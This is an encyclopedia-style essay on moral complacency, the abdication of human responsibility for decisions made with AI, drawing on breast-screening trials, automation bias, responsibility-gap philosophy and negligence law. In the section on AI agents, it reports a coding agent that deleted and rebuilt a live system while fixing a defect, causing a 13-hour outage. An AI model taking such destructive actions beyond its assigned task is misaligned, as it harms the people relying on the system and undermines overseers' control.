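# Moral complacency in decisions made with AI

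## Responsibility for a decision made with AI

Moral complacency, a term the philosopher Marten Kaas introduced in 2024, is a state in which people abdicate responsibility for decisions and behaviour that their use of AI brings about. They stop treating a decision as theirs to make and answer for, even though they still should. The idea builds on older work by philosophers on when people are responsible for what their machines do, and by psychologists and engineers on how people behave once a machine takes over part of their job. Both apply to AI-assisted decisions, in which an AI system contributes a recommendation, a score, a draft or an action, but a person or institution answers for the decision.

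In breast screening, the European standard is for two radiologists to read each mammogram. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* describes a study at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022 that used data from 55,581 women to test whether one radiologist and a commercial AI system could replace the two radiologists. Suppose a radiologist working with such a system notices a faint irregularity, but the software has flagged nothing and she lets the scan pass. A year later, the patient has a tumour. The hospital, the software company and the radiologist all had some part in that outcome, and the radiologist may sincerely feel that the decision was not really hers.

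### How AI enters a decision

In some clinics, the software only puts a mark or a risk score on the image, and the radiologist interprets it. Other systems recommend an outcome, such as calling the patient back for more tests, and the radiologist can accept or reject the recommendation.

AI can also narrow the options before anyone has looked at a case. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, a commercial system scored the mammograms of about half of them from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 9 or less, and two read each scan that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The radiologists who read alone had not chosen to do without a colleague. The arrangement worked well. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported that 1.55 cancers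 per 1,000 women came to light between screenings with AI, and 1.76 without. Handing part of a decision to a machine can therefore be good for patients, but whether anyone has abdicated responsibility is a separate question from whether the machine is accurate.

Some highly automated systems act unless a person stops them. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) gives the example of the US Army's Patriot missile system in the Iraq war, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) refers to a scale with ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that makes every decision without human input. The level of automation affects what a person can reasonably answer for, because it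 changes the time and information they have.

### Duty, blame and the feeling of responsibility

"Responsibility" has several senses, and in the radiologist's case one can apply without another. Forward-looking responsibility is the duty to see that something is done properly, and a person has it before any outcome. The radiologist owes the woman a careful reading whether or not there is a tumour to find. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who should explain, take the blame or make amends after the outcome.

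The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts an argument that the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn made to software developers. Gotterbarn held that if responsibility only means finding someone to blame, everyone has a reason to look for excuses. Developers can easily find them, such as being far from the harm or being one of a large team. A developer who accepts a duty to have regard for other people can't escape it by blaming a colleague.

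Backward-looking responsibility does not always end in blame. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener, in *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, distinguishes being blameworthy from being answerable, which means having an obligation to explain one's conduct to certain people. The radiologist may owe the woman an explanation of why the scan passed and still have a good excuse.

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person reports being, and it can be higher or lower than their actual responsibility. A doctor can feel guilty about a death that nobody could have prevented, or untroubled by one that a second look would have averted. Researchers can measure felt responsibility with a questionnaire, but deciding whether someone was responsible requires an argument about that person's duties and circumstances. A low score is a sign of moral complacency only if the person had a duty to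 take responsibility for the decision.

### Control and knowledge

In most philosophical accounts, responsibility depends on control and knowledge, both of which AI can weaken. The person must have had some influence over what happened and been free to act differently. They must also have been able to foresee, at least roughly, what the action might lead to.

Automation weakens control partly through speed, as with the ten-second veto, and partly by spreading a decision over many people, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the screening example, a company trained the software, a hospital bought it, a manager chose the score at which a scan gets a second reader, and the radiologist worked through the day's list. Each had only a little control. Automation can also remove discretion entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tax and welfare offices where software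 applies the rules and the officials who meet citizens can hardly question or change the result.

Users' knowledge is limited because many AI systems are opaque, which means that users cannot see or understand how the systems reach their outputs. Kiener mentions an image-recognition network that can base a single decision on more than 20 million parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. More ordinary kinds of ignorance may matter as much. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) cites a system that read eye scans well from one machine but poorly from another, until its developers corrected for the difference. A doctor using such a system could not tell from the output alone that the choice of machine had affected the reading. Software can also lack relevant information. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023),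 on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA, points out in a discussion of loan decisions that a computer can only process the kinds of data it is equipped to receive. Similarly, a radiologist may know that the woman has felt a lump, but software that receives only images does not have that information.

None of this shows that the radiologist lacked enough control or knowledge, since she could look at the scan even though she could not look inside the network. And a person who lacks control at the critical moment may have given it up earlier. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer when the crash comes but who chose to drink. A radiologist who has stopped looking carefully at scans that the software passes is in a similar position. However, responsibility can be traced back only so far.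 Kiener suggests that if the hospital had good grounds for adopting the system and took proper care, the decision to run a risk may not be enough on its own to make anyone responsible for the particular harm that followed.

Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a supposed situation in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias put forward the idea in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that a manufacturer normally transfers control of a product to its user through the operating manual. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode. Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning in use upsets this division, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict its behaviour.

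The AI second reader is far from this situation, as one of Matthias's own examples shows. In that example, a system diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in remote areas with no senior pathologist. Matthias rejects the idea of having an expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the machine is meant for places without an expert. In breast screening, a radiologist is there to examine the image. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, since Matthias also thinks that people cannot supervise a machine that has better information than they do, and an AI system may pick up patterns that no radiologist can see. Still, a responsibility gap requires that nobody can fairly be held responsible, so it differs from moral complacency, in which someone can be but has stopped acting as though they are responsible.

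### Complacency, bias and overtrust

The problem in the reading room may have been automation complacency, a term from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It means watching an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants, so that its faults go unnoticed. It arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found it in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. According to Challen and colleagues, people in medicine are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift.

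Automation bias means following an automated cue, or the absence of one, when accessible evidence contradicts it. The person may never check that evidence (weak bias) or may see it and follow the machine anyway (strong bias). Either can lead to an error of commission, which is acting on a wrong recommendation, or an error of omission, which is missing something because the system did not flag it. A radiologist who dismisses an irregularity because the software marked nothing makes an error of omission. The effect is reportedly strongest when the machine classes a case as normal. This is a problem for screening, where normal is nearly always the right answer. In the Stockholm study, screening found cancer in only about one woman in 200, so a radiologist can accept "normal" for weeks and see very little that would teach her to be more careful.

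Overtrust is trusting a system more than its performance warrants. It is a belief or attitude, and it can lead to both of the other failings. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes, which carried an advanced radar and weapons system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Two American ships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains did not dispute the Vincennes's mistaken identification because they assumed the Vincennes had information from Aegis that they lacked.

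People can fail in any of these ways without being morally complacent. If a tired radiologist misses a tumour and later says she should have looked harder, she has monitored the system badly but has not disowned the decision. Conversely, a doctor might check every output carefully and still regard the outcome as the computer's responsibility. Challen and colleagues link poor monitoring to disowning the decision when they write that clinicians who accept a machine's guidance and stop searching are "perhaps transferring responsibility for decision-making onto the machine". They are right to say "perhaps", because a record of errors cannot show whose decision the clinicians thought it was.

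### Earlier accounts of shifting the blame

In a 1996 essay on accountability in a computerized society, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone to account. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited them. Three of the barriers are the problem of many hands, the habit of treating software bugs as unavoidable, and companies' practice of claiming ownership of their software while refusing liability for it. The fourth, the computer as scapegoat, is the closest to moral complacency, because people shift blame to a computer system as if it were a moral actor. But the scapegoat is mainly an excuse people give after something has gone wrong, and Nissenbaum was as concerned with developers and companies as with users.

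The psychologist Albert Bandura argued in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) that people ordinarily refrain from harmful acts because they expect to condemn themselves for them. Displacement of responsibility removes this restraint. People who see their actions as dictated by an authority do not feel personally responsible, so they do things they would otherwise reject. Bandura also noted that such people are often conscientious. The most effective functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the harm they cause. Someone who diligently follows a hospital's AI protocol could fit that description.

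But Bandura's examples are soldiers, officials and the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who believed they were giving another person electric shocks. There, a human authority gave the orders and explicitly accepted responsibility. Software cannot accept responsibility. For Bandura's mechanism to apply to software, people would have to treat the computer as an authority anyway, or think that the institution behind it had accepted responsibility.

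Cummings argued in 2006 that an interface can become a "moral buffer", psychological distance that lets people separate themselves from the consequences of their actions. Cummings distinguishes this buffer from Bandura's moral disengagement and treats it as a channel through which disengagement can happen. The main medical example is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but if its predictions keep turning out right, busy staff may start to treat them as the default. A doctor could then say that the computer decided to turn off life support. Cummings presents this as a possibility and does not document a case. Most of the supporting evidence comes from other settings, such as Milgram's finding that 70% of participants refused to give the shocks when they could see the victim and only 35% when they could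 not. Interviews with 29 computer science students are more relevant. They suggested that even technically trained people hold computers at least partly responsible for computer error, but the group was small and the students were not answering for any decision of their own.

Elish worries about the opposite injustice, in which a person becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers reported human error. The operators had made things worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, and the reading they relied on was wrong. Elish claims only that the operators took blame that also belonged to designers, managers and regulators. Operators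 are not always the ones blamed. When a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, a newspaper blamed a computer mistake in its headline.

AI agents, which carry out tasks without a prompt at each step, have made the problem more pressing. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that requiring human review often shields the organisation from liability. They say real oversight requires an explanation of what the agent proposes and why, enough time to assess it, and a power of refusal that the system cannot bypass. They apply Elish's idea to an incident in December 2025, when Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called it user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented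 the failure, which is hard to reconcile with their own advice to give agents only the permissions a task requires. Although nobody could step in once the deletion had begun, somebody could have restricted the agent's access beforehand. Anyone alleging moral complacency has to identify that person and when he or she could still have acted.

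## What moral complacency is and how it is said to arise

Kaas introduced the concept in *The perfect technological storm* (2024). Kaas argues that AI systems that replace people in making decisions are extremely good at calculating but lack judgment, and that three problems converge when people use these systems: the systems are opaque, people trust them too much, and it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. Kaas thinks this convergence can lull people into moral complacency and make them lose meaningful human control over the outcomes.

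### Reckoning and judgment

The first step relies on the distinction between reckoning and judgment that the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Smith says that computers reckon, meaning that they manipulate representations, such as numbers or words, with no commitment to whether the world is as represented. Judgment is careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. To have judgment, a system would have to distinguish things in the world from its own representations of them, and the actual from the merely possible. It would also have to care about the difference.

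If a clerk enters 70 kilograms as a small child's weight, a program that calculates drug doses from recorded weights will do the arithmetic correctly and recommend a dangerous dose. A nurse would look at the child and know the record was wrong. Programmers could add a rule to catch the mistake, but on Smith's view the program still wouldn't care what happened to the child.

*Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (Pamuk, 2023) discusses Smith's two fears about reckoning. He fears that people will give machines tasks that need judgment, and that they will be so impressed by calculation that they come to value it above judgment in each other. Moser and colleagues (2021), who write about management, also warn that organisations may mistake reckoning for judgment as they rely more on algorithms. They mention Smith's suggestion to put special marks around words such as "recognition"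 and "decision-making" when the words describe machines, so that readers don't take them literally.

The distinction helps explain why leaving a decision to a machine could amount to abdication. A doctor who asks a colleague to take over a case passes it to someone who can care about the patient and answer for the outcome. If Smith is right, a machine can do neither, so a doctor who leaves the case to one has stopped taking responsibility without passing it to anyone else.

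Pamuk objects that Smith's idea of judgment is highly idealized, and that people often fall short of it too. Smith also gives no way to tell which tasks need judgment and which need only reckoning, and much human work looks like reckoning. Some moral theories don't recognize the distinction. A utilitarian, for whom the right action is the one with the best overall consequences, might see a moral decision as a very hard calculation.

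These are good objections to Smith, but the argument about abdication needs only one claim from the theory, that a machine cannot answer for a decision. Most philosophers who write about responsibility accept that claim for current systems. An AI system could become more accurate than any doctor and still be unable to answer for a death. Whether its accuracy would give doctors a good reason to defer to it is a separate question.

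The claim that AI is "different in kind from all previous machines and tools" is harder to defend. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* argues instead that many of AI's ethical problems come from a long-standing practice of delegating authority to artefacts, which AI intensifies. Pamuk also points out that technical calculation was displacing judgment in politics well before today's AI. The captains who deferred to the Vincennes in 1988 were trusting Aegis, which few people would now call AI. Kaas could drop this claim without much loss, since people can become complacent about a new version of an old kind of machine. Dropping it would also make decades of research on older automation relevant to moral complacency.

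### The perfect storm

Opacity, the first of the three problems, deprives people of information they need to make a judgment. A doctor who cannot tell why a system recommends a treatment, for example, has little to weigh against her own view. The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic irresponsibility* draws on health policy research to make a similar argument, that AI erodes judgment and so blurs or even removes people's sense of responsibility. Opacity is the first reason it gives.

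For the second problem, Kaas treats overtrust and automation bias as the same thing. They often occur together, but a nurse who follows an alarm she thinks is wrong because hospital rules discourage her from ignoring it shows automation bias without overtrust. An experiment in which people follow bad advice therefore does not necessarily show that they trusted it.

The third problem, ascribing responsibility, is partly the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson was one of the first to describe it, in writing about government officials. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes cases where something has gone wrong and nobody knows who is responsible from cases where a group needs to act together to get something done. The article adds that people in such groups tend to play down the ethical significance of their own actions. This tendency connects the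 problem to moral complacency, because it affects how people see their own part in a decision as well as how outsiders assign blame.

The form of the argument closely resembles one in climate ethics. Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, argued that climate change brings together three sets of problems. It is global, so no single country can solve it. It is intergenerational, so much of the harm falls on people who are not yet alive. And existing moral and political theories deal badly with both features. Gardiner concluded that this convergence makes people extremely vulnerable to moral corruption, so they might fail to act even if philosophers answered all the other ethical questions. Kaas also argues that three converging problems make people vulnerable, but to moral complacency rather than moral corruption.

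In the older argument, Gardiner also lists complacency among the ways moral corruption can arise, along with distraction, unreasonable doubt, selective attention and hypocrisy. But he gives this corruption a motive. People alive now benefit from burning fossil fuels and can leave most of the harm to their descendants, so they are inclined to accept weak arguments for delay. The word "lulling" suggests no such motive, but users of AI may have one, because leaving a decision to a machine can save them work and let them shift the blame.

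A storm argument is interesting only if opacity, overtrust and unclear responsibility make each other worse. Otherwise, it is just a list of problems that people could deal with one at a time.

### An example from cancer treatment

*Diffused responsibility*, an article on AI in clinical decisions, describes an imaginary case in which the problems could reinforce each other. A "digital tumor board" recommends surgery rather than radiotherapy for a cancer patient whose general health makes surgery risky. The clinician may disagree but follows the recommendation because the system has always been right before. The patient suffers significant harm.

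Suppose the clinician is an oncologist and the patient has a weak heart. The system does not show how much weight, if any, it gave to the heart condition, so she can judge the system only by its record. Most of its earlier cases were routine, and in those it recommended what she would have done anyway. The system's opacity therefore makes it easier for her to trust it too much, because this record is a poor guide to how it handles unusual patients.

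Overtrust then leaves her knowing even less about the system. She used to write down her own treatment plan before looking at the recommendation, so she could notice a possible weakness in the software when the two disagreed. Now that she trusts the system, she skips this step. If her colleagues do the same, the hospital collects no record of disagreements and has no obvious reason to ask the manufacturer for better explanations.

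After the operation goes wrong, the hospital tries to find out why. The training data may have included too few patients with heart disease, the hospital's software may have failed to pass on part of the patient's file, or the recommendation may have been a sensible risk that turned out badly. Nobody can rule out any of these explanations because nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its recommendation. The manufacturer can blame the hospital's data, the hospital can blame the manufacturer, and both can blame the oncologist. Responsibility is often hard to assign when many people contribute to an outcome, which is known as the problem of many hands, and the system's opacity makes it harder.

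Unclear responsibility can also increase trust. The oncologist knows that a hospital committee approved the system and assumes that the committee checked how it deals with frail patients. The committee assumed that doctors would catch such cases. Each feels safe because of a check that the other is not making. By this stage the oncologist may see her signature as a formality and tell the family that the system chose surgery. She has abdicated responsibility for a decision that she could have made differently, since she had noticed the heart condition in the file.

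None of these steps is inevitable. Some doctors distrust a system because they can't see how it works, and a hospital can make one named person review every disagreement.

Moral complacency does not require all three problems. An official can hide behind a simple published formula, which isn't opaque because anyone can check it. A manager may use a hiring tool as an excuse while knowing that it is poor, so she doesn't overtrust it. A doctor who works alone may let software decide even though everyone knows that the doctor is responsible. These cases are compatible with Kaas's claim that the three problems together make people especially vulnerable to moral complacency. That claim is about how people behave, and experiments on overtrust can test only part of it.

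### What kind of state it is

Two verbs in Kaas's definition are in tension. "Lull" describes something that happens to people, often without their noticing, whereas "abdicate" describes something they do. *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* describes the more active version, in which people move decisions to technology and can then say "it is not my responsibility". The oncologist, by contrast, never decided to let the system take over.

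The two verbs are consistent if people are lulled into complacency and then abdicate once they are complacent. The oncologist drifted into trusting the system, but she abdicates each time she signs a plan she has not really considered. The manager with the poor hiring tool also abdicates, but she is not complacent, because she knows exactly what she is doing. Whether people are culpable for complacency they drifted into depends partly on what they should have noticed along the way.

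It is also unclear whether moral complacency is a belief, a feeling or a pattern of conduct. It could be the mistaken belief that the machine is responsible. Buddeberg, in *Shared responsibility for the use of AI*, observes that when a system analyses and evaluates the data for a moral decision, people can get the impression that the system is the authority responsible for the outcome. But people can abdicate responsibility without believing this. A doctor might approve all of a system's recommendations without reading them and still agree, if asked, that she is responsible.

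Feelings do not settle whether someone has abdicated a decision, either. A benefits officer who approves a computer's refusals without reading them may feel terrible about it, but her guilt does not mean that she is making the decisions. Conduct seems a better criterion, since abdicating involves failing to do what one's role requires. On its own, though, it is too broad, because exhaustion can produce the same behaviour.

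Moral complacency is most plausibly an attitude that shows in conduct. A morally complacent person does not treat the decision as her own. She does not weigh the case for herself before the outcome, or explain the decision and make amends in her own name afterwards. Her beliefs, feelings and actions are all evidence of the attitude, but none of them is conclusive alone.

On this reading, institutions can be morally complacent too. A hospital has no feelings, but it can be run so that nobody treats a decision as theirs. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) point out in *Artificial agents* that philosophers often regard corporations, universities and states as moral agents. One reason is that an organisation's procedures can produce a decision that none of its members directly supports. If organisations are moral agents, a hospital that buys a digital tumour board and gives nobody the job of monitoring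 it could be complacent even if every doctor is conscientious. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* describes business leaders who increasingly think they can delegate ethics to intelligent machines and so need not become more responsible themselves. The article bases this partly on its authors' own experience, so it is weak evidence of how common the attitude is.

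Moral complacency differs from two other effects that philosophers attribute to automation. Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* explains moral deskilling, an idea that Shannon Vallor developed, as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of practice. A deskilled doctor may want to decide for herself but no longer be able to. A complacent doctor may still have the skill but not use it, and can become deskilled as a result. John Danaher's "crisis of moral patiency" is broader. A moral patient is someone whom others can treat rightly or wrongly, whether or not that person acts. Danaher worries that robots will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible agents, so that they become mere patients. People could become passive in this way without failing in any particular duty, whereas moral complacency always concerns a decision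 that somebody should answer for.

### Whether a responsibility gap leaves anything to abdicate

People can abdicate only a responsibility they have. So if AI creates a true responsibility gap, in which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible, it seems that nobody can be morally complacent about the outcome. This is a difficulty for Kaas, who counts the problem of ascribing responsibility among the causes of moral complacency.

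One solution is to say that somebody is responsible, but other people cannot tell who, and perhaps the responsible person can't either. This uncertainty can encourage people to abdicate responsibility, as it did with the oncologist and the committee. Even a false belief in a responsibility gap could have that effect. Medsker and Virmani argue that people who mistake a system's ability to work independently for moral agency gain a way to deflect responsibility.

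Another solution is to separate duty from blame. Responsibility gaps usually concern backward-looking responsibility, particularly blame. Even if nobody could fairly blame the oncologist for what a learning system did, she had a duty to consider the patient's heart before the operation, and she could abdicate that duty.

Some philosophers think that responsibility gaps are real and occasionally useful. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues against trying to plug or explain away every gap. A tragic choice is one in which every option involves a serious moral loss, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator. Letting a machine choose might spare people a burden. If Danaher is right, handing over a decision is not always a moral failing. But someone still has to judge whether a choice is suitable to hand over, and could be complacent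 in making that judgment.

### Control gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks deny that responsibility gaps exist. They define a gap as a situation in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent has done, but no human is open to blame for it. They argue that the two halves of this definition contradict each other. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it to someone, and people can have a reason to do something only if they are able to do it. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it to someone, and there is no gap.

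The argument succeeds against that definition, but it does not show that someone is always responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that some harms are accidents for which blame is not fitting. They also object to assuming that if a human would deserve blame for an act, somebody must deserve blame when a machine does the same thing. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons may be more like a young child, and nobody supposes that someone else must always be to blame when a child does harm.

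Their account of indirect responsibility does more to solve the puzzle about abdication. They distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what an artificial agent does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, safety officers and managers at a large industrial plant fail to put crucial safety measures in place, and a machine breaks down and injures a worker. The operators have an excuse, because the safety measures were not their job, but the safety officers and managers are indirectly to blame. People who set up a machine to escape blame cannot succeed, because setting it up for that purpose is blameworthy.

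Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would rather talk about control gaps. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A control gap exists when an agent's causal control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine without moral agency, should imitate. A drunk driver, for example, still has causal control of the car but can no longer respond properly to the reasons for braking. The shortfall counts as a gap if the agent exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk, and the limit on acceptable risk may be stricter for machines than for people. On their account, enablers have a duty of moral control, which requires them to make sure that no such gap exists. The duty applies before anything goes wrong, since a control gap can exist for years without causing an accident.

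A digital tumour board that ignores heart disease would have a control gap if it put frail patients at unacceptable risk. The hospital could close the gap by having the software improved, by giving doctors the information and authority to correct it, or by not using it for frail patients. If managers know about the risk and leave it to the system, they have abdicated a clear responsibility, even if every operation so far has gone well.

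This account also shifts attention away from the operator. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that a control gap can excuse operators when it prevents them from doing their job properly and they could do nothing about it. A doctor who had no way to discover that the software ignored heart disease might have this excuse, but the oncologist does not, because she noticed the condition herself.

### Responsibility abundance

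In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues instead that the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible, in the sense of being answerable rather than blameworthy. On this view, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability because the person need not have done anything wrong.

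The main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care runs over and kills a child. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this reaction with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason someone fails to satisfy remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting anyone. Since he has hit a child, the next best thing includes answering to the parents, even if all he can truthfully tell them is that he did his best.

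With AI, many people can be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused a crash, but one foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, and that each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people become involved. But a person whose faulty backup system would have caused the crash, had something else not caused it first, is not answerable, because that person's work did not contribute to it.

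Kiener argues that this abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but singling out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. The dilemma offers a better way to understand the third of Kaas's problems. Responsibility may be hard to ascribe because there is so much of it, in which case people still have a great deal of responsibility that they can abdicate. An engineer who knows that dozens of others are equally answerable may also find it easy to keep quiet.

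Kiener admits that the argument for strict answerability is not conclusive, and David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, explicitly denies that the lorry driver is answerable. Critics could also accept answerability and say that the gap in blame remains. That objection matters less for moral complacency than for the debate about such gaps, because someone who owes an explanation and refuses to treat the matter as theirs has abdicated something, whether or not they deserve blame. But the account makes so many people answerable that answerability alone cannot show who is complacent. A tester who did careful work and would gladly explain it has abdicated nothing. The oncologist is in a worse position than the lorry driver, because she can't truthfully tell the family that she did her best.

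### Failing to see an outcome as one's own

In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) gives the account closest to Kaas's and distinguishes three forms of responsibility. Culpability is deserving blame, accountability is the obligation to explain one's decisions, and active responsibility is the forward-looking duty that comes with a role and a willingness to take it on. Khomkhunsorn argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and active responsibility, but not in culpability.

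The argument about culpability depends on what kind of control responsibility requires. Matthias assumed that it requires direct control over what the machine does. Khomkhunsorn thinks that indirect control is enough and relies on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory of meaningful human control, which has two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the whole system of people, machines and institutions must respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved must understand what the system can and cannot do, and must be morally aware enough to answer for its behaviour. If a system designed to meet these conditions does unacceptable harm, someone has failed in their part of the design, supervision or use. Khomkhunsorn acknowledges that finding that person may be very difficult.

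An accountability gap arises when people fail to see an AI system's actions as their own. Khomkhunsorn suggests that as a system becomes more reliable, people start to see it as an independent agent that can take responsibility for itself. They distance themselves from the results and, in Khomkhunsorn's word, "abdicate" their role. This makes them less able to take responsibility, but others can still hold them responsible, and they can deserve blame for carelessness, for example.

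This is very nearly a description of moral complacency, and it removes the puzzle. The oncologist is still obliged to explain the operation, but she lacks the sense that the decision was hers, so "gap" is a slightly misleading word for it. The account also clarifies why Kaas mentions moral complacency and the loss of meaningful human control together. If everyone who could answer for a system has stopped seeing its results as their own, nobody meets the tracing condition, and moral complacency would then be one way of losing meaningful human control.

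Research only partly supports these psychological claims, which Khomkhunsorn presents as the findings of a substantial body of work. The main source for the loss of ownership is Cummings, who presented the "moral buffer" only as a possibility. There is much more research on automation bias and automation complacency, but it mainly concerns people who miss a machine's errors, which they can do without disowning the decision. To find out whether reliable AI weakens people's sense of ownership over their decisions, researchers have to ask them how responsible they feel or observe how they explain those decisions when challenged.

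## How moral complacency differs from negligence

A loan officer who rejects every applicant a scoring system marks as high-risk, without opening their files, looks careless. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied carelessness as negligence, and Kaas's term "moral complacency" would be unnecessary if it meant the same thing. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

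### Negligence in law

In civil law, people are negligent if they owe someone a duty of care, breach that duty and so cause the person harm. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, mentions a doctor who fails to check a patient's allergies and prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. A claim against her fails if any part of the definition is not met. If the patient tolerates the drug, she was careless but did no harm. If she asked and the patient knew of no allergy, she caused harm but probably breached no duty. And if the patient's rash came from something he ate, her carelessness did not cause it.

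The law requires ordinary prudence, not maximal prudence. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, imagines a walker called Ed who strays onto private land. Ed could have looked up the boundaries in a municipal office before he set out, but he was not negligent if he watched for signs and missed them. Rosen thinks the same standard applies in morality. By this standard, a loan officer need not audit the data that engineers used to train the scoring system, but she may well have to read the bank statements in the applicant's file.

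Criminal law usually requires a worse failure. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1962 as a template for US states, says that people act negligently when they "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and are not. Their failure to notice it must also be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a similar provision, leaves the jury to weigh factors such as the size of the risk and the defendant's purpose and knowledge.

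A reckless person, by contrast, has noticed the risk and "consciously disregards" it. The Code also covers wilful blindness, the lawyers' term for avoiding finding things out. Someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it does not exist.

All these definitions concern what people did, what they noticed and what they should have noticed, not whose decision they thought it was. A careless doctor is negligent whether she blames herself, the pharmacist or the prescribing software.

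### Whether unwitting carelessness deserves blame

Philosophers use a broader definition. *Nobody's Perfect* (2019) describes negligence as an unwitting failure to meet a standard that the person was competent to meet. On this definition, a doctor who never asks about allergies is negligent even if none of her patients is harmed. Philosophers are puzzled about why an unwitting failure deserves blame, since the doctor did not choose to endanger anyone and did not know that she was doing so.

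A common answer is that the blame comes from an earlier choice, such as the drunk driver's choice to drink. In *Culpability and Ignorance*, Rosen (2003) defends a general principle of this kind, that people who act from ignorance are to blame for what they do only if they are to blame for being ignorant. For example, someone who unknowingly trespasses is to blame if he carelessly ignored well-marked signs, but not if he looked for them properly.

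Tracing blame back through a person's ignorance may never reach a culpable choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this with the example of John, who works at a fitness centre and presses a button he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John may be to blame for not knowing what the button did, because he threw away the operating booklet without reading it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls this a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant that their later conduct is wrong. But if John did not realise that he ought to read the booklet, then he also acted from ignorance when he threw it away, and he is to blame for throwing it away only if he is to blame for not realising this.

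Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, who developed the argument, conclude that people are to blame for a wrong done in ignorance only if it traces back to an act they knew was wrong, all things considered, and did anyway. Such acts are probably rare, so if Rosen and Zimmerman are right, most people who do wrong in ignorance are not to blame for it, and many everyday judgments about negligence are mistaken.

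Tracing is particularly hard when people work with machines, because they tend to become careless gradually. A loan officer might read every file in her first month, half of them after six months and none by the end of the year, without ever deciding to stop. Nothing in that year would correspond to the moment when John threw the booklet away.

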